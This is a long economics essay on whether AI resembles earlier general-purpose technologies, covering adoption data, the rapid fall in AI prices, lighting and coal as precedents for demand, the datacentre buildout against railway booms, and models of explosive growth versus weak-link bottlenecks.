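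The strongest objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI might invent its own successors. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, a sympathetic account of both camps, points out that cars changed the world without turning themselves into fighter jets. He reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that recursive self-improvement will arrive by 2028. Earlier technologies helped produce their successors, since engineers design new chips on computers and computers depend on electricity, but people had the ideas. If AI systems come to have many of those ideas, the time between one general-purpose technology and the next could shrink.

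*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends this to workers. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and it is not clear where they would go if machines took over that too. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) thinks that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology and that such technologies usually transform societies gradually, but that AI could also turn out to be a "revolutionary" technology, a much rarer category.

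That seems the most sensible position, because the two claims concern different stages. Factory owners in 1905 could plan around a motor that would change little by 1915, so the dynamo is good evidence about how firms absorb a given tool but poor evidence about one that improves severalfold while they absorb it.

### How far adoption has got

AI has spread faster than earlier technologies, at least as measured by the share of people who have used it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly survey Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, 54.6% had used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They estimate that at a similar stage about 20% of people had taken up the personal computer and about 30% the internet. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's lead, because a computer in 1984 cost a month's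 wages or more, while a chatbot is free.

Use at work was much less intensive. In the same survey, 37% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs, but they used it in only 5.7% of all working hours. The time they saved came to about 1.6% of all working hours. Most headlines report only how many people have used AI, which doesn't show how much they use it.

Surveys of companies show a similar gap. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026 reported that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in at least one business function, but in nearly every function, fewer than one in ten had deployed AI agents. The US Census Bureau, whose survey includes small firms, found much lower adoption, with fewer than a fifth of American businesses using AI at the end of 2025.

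By a crude comparison, AI has spread five or six times as fast as the electric motor. AI reached 5.7% of American working hours in under three years, whereas electric motors took about sixteen years from their first use in a factory to reach nearly 5% of drive power. Electric motors then took another twenty years to reach half of drive power, in 1919. If AI kept up its pace, it would reach half of working hours in about four more years, around 2029. But an hour in which someone consults a chatbot is not equivalent to a unit of horsepower, and supplying half of drive power was not enough to bring electricity's large gains, which came when factories gave up their line shafts.

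Most office use of AI still resembles replacing the steam engine with one big motor, because people ask a chatbot to draft the same report for the same meeting. Coding agents have gone further, perhaps as far as group drive. The national statistics so far fit this picture. In May 2026 Thompson described American growth as average and noted that unemployment was under 5%. These figures are evidence against predictions of a transformation by now, but they can't show whether it will take five years or thirty, because the J-curve, slow diffusion and a rapid change that is about to begin would all produce similar figures at this stage. A better early sign would be the share of working hours in firms that have rebuilt their procedures around agents, which neither the *AI Index* nor the Census Bureau's figure measures.

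## When thinking gets cheap: prices, demand and investment

How quickly firms take up AI depends partly on what it costs. In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a study of how that cost has changed. For each date, they found the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score on a benchmark and worked out what its answers cost, counting every token. They did this rather than just track the price per token because models differ in quality and in how many tokens they use.

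Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists the five benchmarks used, with data from 2023 onwards: two sets of mathematics problems (OTIS Mock AIME and the first three levels of FrontierMath), the science exam GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles, and puzzles based on unfamiliar games. On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8% of what it was (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall. Prices fell somewhat faster in mathematics (50 to 52% a quarter) and more slowly in the games (39 to 43%).

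*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. (Epoch adjusts scores so that guessing earns zero, so 75% means that 81.25% of the answers were right.) Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

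At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months, so the example is far from typical. It does fit the pattern that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by an average of 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, the average fall is 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up, but the study did not test this.

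### Comparing AI with electricity and batteries

Epoch compared the fall in AI prices with four other technologies. Residential electricity in the United States became 1.05 times cheaper each year, on average, between 1892 and 1973. Dividing 13 by 1.05 gives about 12, which makes AI look only 12 times as fast, but this ignores compounding. A better comparison is how long electricity would have taken to become 13 times cheaper:

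ln 13 / ln 1.05 = 2.565 / 0.0488 ≈ 53 years

AI did it in one year, so its price fell about 53 times as fast. Epoch's own ratio is 54, because it worked from unrounded figures. The same method gives the other ratios: AI prices fell about 18 times as fast as those of lithium-ion batteries, six times as fast as computing and four times as fast as DNA sequencing. The yearly rates translate into these halving times:

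| Technology | Period | Cheaper each year by a factor of | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | from 2023 | 13 | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84 | 14 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51 | 20 months |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16 | 4.7 years |
| Residential electricity, United States | 1892–1973 | 1.05 | 14 years |

The periods compared differ greatly in length. Epoch has three years of detailed data on AI, with rougher evidence back to late 2021, while the other series run for between 24 and 81 years. A fairer test might compare each technology's best few years. By the US National Human Genome Research Institute's figures, sequencing a human genome cost about $7 million in October 2007 and about $29,000 three years later, falling roughly sixfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, AI's rate is only about 1.4 times that.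 AI is still ahead, but the claim that it is "faster than any other transformative technology" depends a good deal on the choice of dates.

### What a benchmark price leaves out

The study describes a customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Real customers rarely do, since they would have to test everything again, so they save less. Emberson and Roodman also acknowledge that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, which would make the same score mean less over time. Investors may also be subsidising part of the fall in prices. In a comment on the summary, Nils Lehr suggested adding AI companies' losses to the price, which he expected would make the curve much flatter.

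For most employers, the largest cost that model prices leave out is probably the human work needed alongside the model. Suppose an AI agent drafts a report for $10 and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends half an hour checking it. The report costs $40. If the agent becomes 13 times cheaper, the report costs $30.77, which is 23% less. Another 13-fold fall saves only 71 cents more. After that, the cost of the report depends almost entirely on whether the agent becomes reliable enough to need less checking, and a falling price at a fixed score does not measure that.

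*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, 2026) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and estimated a somewhat slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year. The central estimates were 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold for competition mathematics and 4.7-fold for a set of real software problems. With only 13 observations, the software estimate had a margin of error wide enough to include no fall at all.

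They also tried to separate the causes. Anyone can run an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published its parameters, so sellers of these models cannot charge much above cost. On GPQA Diamond, the price of performance from open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.43, which leaves 3.2 for better algorithms. Including the other models raises the total to 5.3-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the extra factor of about 1.15 to companies accepting thinner margins:

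3.2 × 1.43 × 1.15 ≈ 5.3

In mathematics, the factor for margins is much larger, about 2.5. Competition can cut margins only until none are left, whereas nobody knows where improvements in algorithms will end.

Although a fixed level of performance became cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the new record-holder uses a hundred times as many, each answer costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending per question. So a firm that is content with last year's quality will pay far less, while one that always buys the best may pay more. Epoch AI has argued that high running costs at the frontier may not burden users for long, because each new capability soon starts to get cheaper too.

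The difference between tokens and tasks also explains why some published estimates of the price decline are much higher. Epoch AI earlier found that the price per token of models reaching a given score fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Reasoning models use many more tokens because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so their cost per question falls more slowly than their price per token.

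### When light became cheap

Economists often look at artificial light to see what a collapsing price does to demand. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, Nordhaus (1996) calculated the cost of light rather than of the candles, gas or electricity that people bought to produce it. He estimated that a traditional price index for light had overstated the growth of its price by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century, because the index tracked the things people bought and missed most of the improvement in what they could do. National statistics could miss AI's progress in the same way. If a subscription stays at $20 a month for three years while the model behind it improves enormously, the recorded price doesn't change unless statisticians adjust it for quality.

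Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, followed British prices and consumption over three centuries. Their unit is a million lumen-hours, roughly the light that a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives off if it burns day and night for two months. Multiplying their price by their figure for consumption gives spending per person, all in pounds of the year 2000:

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person | Share of income |
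|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% |

In the nineteenth century the price of light fell 32-fold and people used over 200 times as much, so spending per person rose sevenfold. In the twentieth century the price fell 100-fold but people used only about 50 times as much, so spending per person halved, although incomes rose fivefold.

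Fouquet and Pearson think that cheap light made new activities possible. Before gas, most people lived in near-darkness after sunset, and a little more light helped them finish the chores. Once they had enough light, they could work, study and socialise in the evening. The cost of pipes still kept many households from using gas until companies introduced coin meters in the 1890s, and poorer families bought paraffin lamps instead. By 2000 the average person used as much light as two 60-watt bulbs burning day and night, and there were fewer dark hours left to light.

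### When cheaper means more spending

The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which people buy more of something when its price falls by 1%. It is different from the elasticity of substitution between inputs. Spending is price times quantity, so when the price falls, spending rises only if the quantity grows by a larger factor, which requires an elasticity above one.

If the price of AI fell 13-fold, a firm that had been spending $130,000 a year on it could buy the same work for $10,000. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, the firm would buy 3.6 times as much work and spend $36,000. With an elasticity of 1, it would buy 13 times as much and spend $130,000, as before. With an elasticity of 1.5, it would buy 47 times as much and spend about $469,000.

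Fouquet and Pearson estimated that the elasticity for lighting was about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at about 1.7 in the 1860s, and fell below one from about 1900. The peak is the least certain part, because their method gave implausible estimates of the effect of income in the 1850s and 1860s, and they had to leave some of them out. But the table above, which does not rely on a statistical model, shows much the same change.

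The economist William Stanley Jevons described a related effect in *The Coal Question* in 1865. More efficient steam engines needed less coal, which made steam power cheaper, and people found more uses for it. Jevons therefore called many people's expectation that such engines would save coal "wholly a confusion of ideas". Economists now call this effect the Jevons paradox. Suppose an improvement doubles the work an engine gets from a ton of coal. If coal is the main cost, the price of power halves, and coal consumption rises only if people want more than twice as much power, so the elasticity of demand must again be above one.

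Cheaper AI need not raise demand for chips, though people now often cite Jevons as if it always must. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) notes that John Maynard Keynes thought Jevons's argument about coal overstrained and exaggerated. *Quotes, data and comments* reproduces Jevons's own qualification that a better engine also costs more to buy and maintain, so an owner has to weigh the extra capital against the fuel saved. In twentieth-century lighting, a 10% gain in efficiency reduced the energy each person used for light, though by less than 5%.

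For AI, the elasticity surely differs by task. A household needs only one tax return a year, so spending on tasks like this falls as they get cheaper. Demand for software is closer to demand for light in 1850, since most firms want many programs that nobody has time to write. Total AI spending therefore depends on how much of cognitive labour is like software, and on whether cheap agents create tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do.

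So far, revenue suggests that demand is very elastic. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that AI companies' combined revenue was running at $345 billion a year in October 2026, 4.2 times the level a year earlier. If the price of a given performance fell 13-fold over the same period, customers bought about 55 times as much at constant quality. This overstates the growth, because not all customers chose the cheapest model. The figures also do not give a true elasticity, because newer models can do work that earlier ones could not do at any price.

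Most of the recent growth seems to come from existing customers. Among the 85,000 firms that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's models has stayed near 45% since July, and OpenAI's share has been flat since the middle of 2025. But Anthropic's customers from the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later, largely because of its coding agent. Victorian households similarly lit more rooms for longer once they were connected to the gas main. This growth can continue for a while, but the firms that have not signed up may be those with the least use for AI.

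### Enough work for the chips

The chips that suppliers will ship by 2027 could bring in much more revenue than this. Li and Bye estimate that they would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of their computing power served paying customers at today's *API prices*, the rates developers charge other companies to use a model in their software. Leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year, which would take it to roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To reach Li and Bye's range by then, it would have to grow about 13-fold to 26-fold in a year.

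One reader, Duane McMullen, objected that assuming current prices is a big assumption when they halve every quarter. The objection is only partly right, because if better algorithms let each chip do three times as much work and the price of that work falls threefold, the chip earns as much as before. The owner of an existing chip loses revenue from the part of the fall that comes from newer, cheaper chips and thinner margins. With Gundlach and colleagues' factors for GPQA Diamond, that part is 1.43 × 1.15, or about 1.65-fold a year. A year at that rate would cut Li and Bye's range to about $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion, which is still above the trend in revenue. With the larger factor for margins in mathematics, the range would fall to between $0.7 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and the gap with the revenue trend might almost disappear.

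A glut would arise because companies order chips and build datacentres long before they know what customers will buy. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt datacentre at about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the owner writes off the up-front cost over five years, the datacentre must earn $8.5 billion a year to break even. Once it is built, the up-front money has been spent, so renting the chips out for anything above the running cost is better than leaving them idle. An owner short of customers could cut prices to nearly 90% below the break-even level and still pay for electricity and staff, though not repay its debts.

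Its competitors would then have to cut their prices too. If the elasticity is 1.5, halving the price raises usage 2.8-fold and revenue by 41%, so the price cuts use up the spare datacentre capacity. If the elasticity is 0.5, usage rises only 41% and revenue falls by 29%. Owners then cut prices again, some default, and orders for new chips stop. Users would get cheap AI in both cases, but in the second case investors would bear the losses.

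Falling prices make this harder for AI companies to avoid. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that customers have little reason to stay with one supplier when a better and cheaper service is likely to appear within months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze their token prices within about six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. AI companies can use spare chips for their own research, which would hide a glut for a time but would pay for the chips only if the research led to products.

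There could instead be a shortage of computing power. If agents become reliable enough for firms to leave them working overnight, demand could jump faster than factories can make memory. The case for this is stronger than it was in 2025, because revenue has since grown faster than investment. The five largest spenders (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, while AI revenue rose more than fourfold. But at that rate the five firms are still investing about $920 billion a year, compared with revenue of $345 billion for the whole sector.

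### The buildout and earlier booms

Measuring investment as a share of GDP lets us compare the AI buildout with much older projects. Understanding AI calculates that the five firms' capital spending came to 1.33% of American GDP in 2025 and 2.3% in the first nine months of 2026. Analysts expect this spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027, which would be over 3%. The figures below for earlier booms are approximate, especially for the nineteenth century, because historians have had to reconstruct GDP for that period.

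| Investment | Time | Share of national GDP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | about 7% |
| American railways | peaks of the 1870s and 1880s | about 5% |
| Five technology firms | January to September 2026 | 2.3% |
| American telecommunications | 2000 | about 1.2% |
| American electric utilities | 1920s | about 1% |
| Manhattan Project | 1944–45 | about 0.4% |

By this measure, the AI buildout has already passed the telecommunications boom and every twentieth-century American project in the table. People often compare it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because both involve a race for a powerful technology. That comparison is not very useful for understanding the economics, because the government paid for the bomb and did not need to recover the money through sales. Electrification is a closer parallel, but the figure for utilities leaves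 out the motors, wiring and new buildings that factories paid for themselves, which were essential to electrification's effect on productivity.

Railways are the closest match for AI investment, both in scale and in how investment ran ahead of demand. However, railway cuttings and embankments last for generations, so trains could still use what a company overbuilt in 1847 a century later. Much AI spending goes on chips that newer ones outclass within a few years. Keeping computing power up to date therefore requires heavy spending every year, and if investment stopped, the existing stock would lose most of its value much sooner than the Victorian railways did.

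Published figures for the AI boom vary widely because they cover different things. The 2.3% covers everything the five firms invest in, so it includes Amazon's warehouses and some datacentres abroad but leaves out other builders. The US Census Bureau's figure for datacentre construction was only about 0.1% of GDP in 2025, because it covers buildings and not the computers inside them. Investment in all information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of GDP that year, but this includes office laptops and payroll programs, and firms would have bought most of these anyway.

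Investment's share of GDP also differs from its contribution to growth. According to Epoch AI, the St. Louis Fed estimated that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. GDP measures what a country produces, so the national accounts count imported chips, most of which come from Taiwan, as investment and then subtract them as imports. American imports of large computers recently exceeded $500 billion a year, up from $200 billion one year earlier. A forecaster who adds up capital spending without subtracting these imports would count Taiwanese output as American.

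During 2026, the largest technology firms have begun to rely on outside money as well as profits to build datacentres. A year earlier, people usually answered talk of a bubble by saying that these firms could pay for their datacentres out of profits. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now each invest more than their operations bring in, for Google the first time in its 22 years as a public company. AI companies including Google, Meta and Oracle have sold or priced over $300 billion of shares this year. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest round and got $11 billion. Borrowing makes a bad investment more dangerous, because the firm may have to sell its chips when everyone else is selling, rather than just having a poor year.

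Understanding AI suggests that OpenAI's disappointing funding round may be a sign that investors are becoming less willing to fund AI companies. Politics could also slow the buildout, since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, in an election where many candidates campaigned against datacentres. Investors could pull back even if AI use doesn't fall, just as British railway shares roughly halved in the late 1840s while passenger numbers kept rising.

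## How much output more AI workers would add

The datacentres that investors are now paying for could supply the working hours of many millions of people. If AI workers were as useful as human ones, the economy might grow faster than it ever has. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the argument that world output could grow by 30% a year or more, along with nine objections to it. It concludes that if AI becomes able to do nearly all work, growth this fast is about as likely as not this century.

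### Why growth might feed itself

The argument has four premises:

- **Labour limits growth.** A country can use part of its output to build more machines, but it cannot build more workers. Each extra machine adds less when there are no extra people to use it.
- **AI can replace labour.** AI systems, with robots where necessary, become able to do essentially everything that workers do.
- **Output can buy AI workers.** They consist of chips, electricity and robots, which factories and power stations can produce. As Epoch AI points out, nobody can double the human population every year, but chipmakers can double the number of AI chips.
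- **Growth therefore feeds itself.** More AI workers produce more output, and part of that output pays for still more AI workers.

AI workers who did research would speed this up, but the argument holds even if technology doesn't improve. The researcher Tom Davidson, who examined the argument in 2021, thinks AI could restart the loop between population and output that sped up growth until about 1900. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

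The speed of the loop depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu took the Cobb–Douglas formula, gave labour an exponent of 0.7 and assumed no technical progress. In this model, output grows by more than 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. If they save 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the actual cost was also about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and the guess that a brain does 10^15 operations a second. If a brain does ten times as many, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the same model gives growth of only about 6% a year. Their estimate also seems to count three years of a chip's work as one. Correcting that raises the cost to about $37,500 and lowers growth to about 16%.

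Counting agents avoids the guess about brains. By Li and Bye's figures, a GB300 chip runs between one and five of the most capable agents, and each agent works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees. A one-gigawatt datacentre costs about $38 billion and could hold roughly 450,000 of these chips, so the hardware costs between $4,000 and $20,000 per full-time equivalent. Chips need replacing every few years, which slows the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if 30% of the stock wore out each year, people would have to save about 40% of output instead of 20%, though some East Asian countries have saved that much. The price of AI workers therefore no longer looks like the main obstacle, but it is much less certain that they can do all the work.

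Demand could also limit how much output more AI workers would add. When a human population doubles, so does the number of consumers, but AI workers buy nothing, so the same people would each have to consume far more to buy the extra output. Erdil and Besiroglu expect this to make explosive growth significantly harder if AI cannot speed up research, though they think consumption still has room to rise. Raising everyone to the living standards of their country's wealthiest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology.

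### A thousand times as much thinking

Suppose that AI can supply cognitive labour but nothing else. Let *C* be the amount of cognitive input and *P* everything else, including manual work, buildings and materials. Economists often combine inputs like these with the *constant-elasticity production function*:

*Y* = (0.5 × *C*^ρ + 0.5 × *P*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and the two 0.5s give the inputs equal weight. Set both inputs to 1, so that output is also 1, and then raise cognitive input to 1,000. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and

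*Y* = (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1)^(−1) ≈ 2

If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × 31.6 + 0.5)^2, or about 266. When σ is 1, the function becomes Cobb–Douglas and output is the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Growth a year if this takes ten years | Cognitive input's share of income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 7% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 32 times | 41% | 50% |
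| 2 | 266 times | 75% | 97% |

With the lowest elasticity, the first tenfold increase in thinking raises output 1.8-fold, and the next hundredfold adds only another 10%. Doubling the physical inputs as well would then double output again. So a country with unlimited AI workers would gain more from doubling its builders and power stations than from adding more AI workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth would still be 7% a year for the decade, but would then stop.

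### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

The economist William Baumol described how this happens over time. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in his day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen, so concerts get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. If people keep buying such services, spending shifts towards activities whose productivity grows slowly, and those activities then limit how fast the whole economy grows.

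Suppose cognitive input grows by 30% a year and everything else by 1%, with equal shares of income at the start and an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.5. Output grows by 13.7% in the first year. After nine years, the cognitive share of income has fallen to about 9% and growth to about 3%. After eighteen years, the share is about 1% and growth is about 1.2%. Farming's share of output has already fallen in this way. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, it dropped from most of the economy to 0.8% because machines made food cheap and people can eat only so much.

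Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones included this effect in a 2018 model of AI. They found that growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything, if the remaining tasks are essential, but that it could explode if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones has since developed the case with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call the hard-to-replace tasks weak links, because these tasks limit output as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain. They imagine that AI does half the work people now do, which accounts for a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, their preferred value, output rises by less than a fifth. It rises by half if the elasticity is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its original level if the elasticity is 0.75.

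Jones and Tonetti's best evidence for a low elasticity is the income that firms earn from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, their share should have kept rising as they became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also cite many estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour that are below one. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, which would allow much larger gains.

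The two pairs of economists also differ on whether workers change tasks. Jones and Tonetti's calculation keeps workers on their old tasks. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, people whose work AI has taken over move to the tasks it can't do, so if those are a tenth of all tasks, ten times as many people can do them. The table below gives output as a multiple of its present level under each assumption, for the same two elasticities and with unlimited AI on every task it can do.

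| Tasks AI cannot do | σ = 1/3, nobody moves | σ = 1/3, everyone moves | σ = 1/2, nobody moves | σ = 1/2, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 25% | 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 32 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 89 | 20 | 400 |

So whether accountants can become good nurses and electricians matters about as much as the elasticity. Neither extreme is realistic, because many people could retrain within a few years but few could overnight. The columns in which everyone moves also assume that displaced workers are as good at their new task as the people already doing it.

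### How long the weak links might last

Jones and Tonetti estimate that, across American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. They expect growth to accelerate because automation spreads this faster improvement to more and more of the economy.

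Their simulations start from this history. If AI continues it, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Incomes would then become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always needed people. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which is 0.5% a year in the simulations.

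The starting figures are shaky because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated them in each decade. They call this measurement heroic. When they halved the resulting rate of automation, the gap between machines and people in private business shrank from 3.6 points to 0.1. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. The assumed pace of automation also matters. Bayesian Investor's reply to Jones, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it assumes AI will take over tasks sooner than Jones expects.

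In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs that a growth explosion had already begun. If computers were good substitutes for other inputs, productivity growth should accelerate, capital should earn a rising share of income and grow faster than output, and information technology should make up a rising share of the capital stock. He found that both shares were rising, but productivity growth was not accelerating and capital was not growing faster than output. The evidence on the elasticity of substitution itself was ambiguous. Extrapolating the two rising shares, he put the explosion about a century away.

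An elasticity above one would not make growth explode quickly either. When Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive each year, growth took about 70 years to become extreme.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025) estimated how much AI would raise productivity over ten years by making existing tasks cheaper. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain in total factor productivity is roughly the share of GDP that comes from the affected tasks, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

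Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of the economy. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs, and labour was a little over half of the total cost, so the saving on each task was about 14.4%. The result is:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

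Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, because early experiments tested tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

The formula is sound for small changes, but these inputs describe the AI of about 2023. The savings came from studies of a writing chatbot and a tool for customer-service staff, and the 23% came from research on computer vision. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied Acemoglu's method with newer studies. It estimated that AI could do at least half the work in 42% of jobs and would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035.

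With much larger inputs, say a 50% saving on tasks that make up 40% of GDP, the formula gives a gain of 20%. Over ten years this adds about 1.8 points a year to growth, a bigger boost than information technology ever gave. But the formula cannot produce explosive growth, because a firm cannot save more than 100% of a cost, so the gain never exceeds the affected share of GDP. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper, objects that he set aside the largest possible effects, such as faster research. Acemoglu's estimate is best read as a forecast for AI used as a cheaper tool in existing jobs, and his critics mostly expect AI to do more than that.

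### Whether the bottlenecks could give way

The bottleneck view holds only if the scarce tasks stay scarce, and high prices give firms a reason to automate them. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, roughly what an industrial welding system cost in 2015, and lasts five years. It costs $20,000 a year before upkeep, so it breaks even against a plumber who earns $60,000 if it does a third as much work. If a shortage of plumbers triples their pay, the robot has to do only a ninth as much. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, firms automate a task when rising wages make the machine cheaper than the worker. AI engineers might also design better and cheaper robots.

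But nobody yet sells a robot that can do a ninth of a plumber's work in an ordinary house. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the difficulty of building general-purpose robots one of the more convincing reasons explosive growth might not happen. Jones and Tonetti's examples of stubborn tasks include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Dementia care would remain a weak link even with excellent robots if patients and their families wanted a person there. Professional chess is similar, since people still pay to watch human players who would lose to a computer.

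Firms can also redesign work to use less of whatever is scarce. A builder can order walls from a factory instead of sending carpenters to the site, and a hospital can use software to write up notes so that nurses spend more of each shift with patients. The elasticity therefore tends to be higher over decades than over months. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model, capital replaces labour more easily once firms can change which tasks machines do.

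Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before land or energy became a firm limit, even without using either more efficiently. They estimate that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, and that the sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly a thousand times as much power as people use. At 30% growth a year, output would increase a hundredfold in about eighteen years.

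Law might be a longer-lasting bottleneck, because a government can require a human doctor or judge however capable AI becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth altogether, because governments that blocked it would give up so much income and military power. They point out that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers got both out anyway. However, smuggling a machine into a country whose rulers want it is easier than openly running a hospital without human doctors where the law requires them.

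### What the figures show by late 2026

American productivity has recently grown faster than before the pandemic. Output per hour in non-farm businesses has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% from July to September 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

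The extra 0.7 points a year match Aghion and Bunel's estimate of AI's effect, but this is probably a coincidence, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT's release. AI may have contributed later in that period. If American workers had made productive use of all the time they reported saving in August 2025, about 1.6% of working hours, that would have added perhaps half a point a year since the end of 2022.

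Quarterly productivity figures also vary too much to be conclusive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported annualised growth of 5.2% for the third quarter of 2025. It first estimated growth of 1.4% for the second quarter of 2026, then revised this to 2.1%. In March 2026, revisions to hours worked and the increase in the fourth quarter of 2025 raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

Economists at the Federal Reserve calculated that the AI buildout would have added about 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth if all the equipment had been American. After subtracting imports, they found that it added only 0.14 points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

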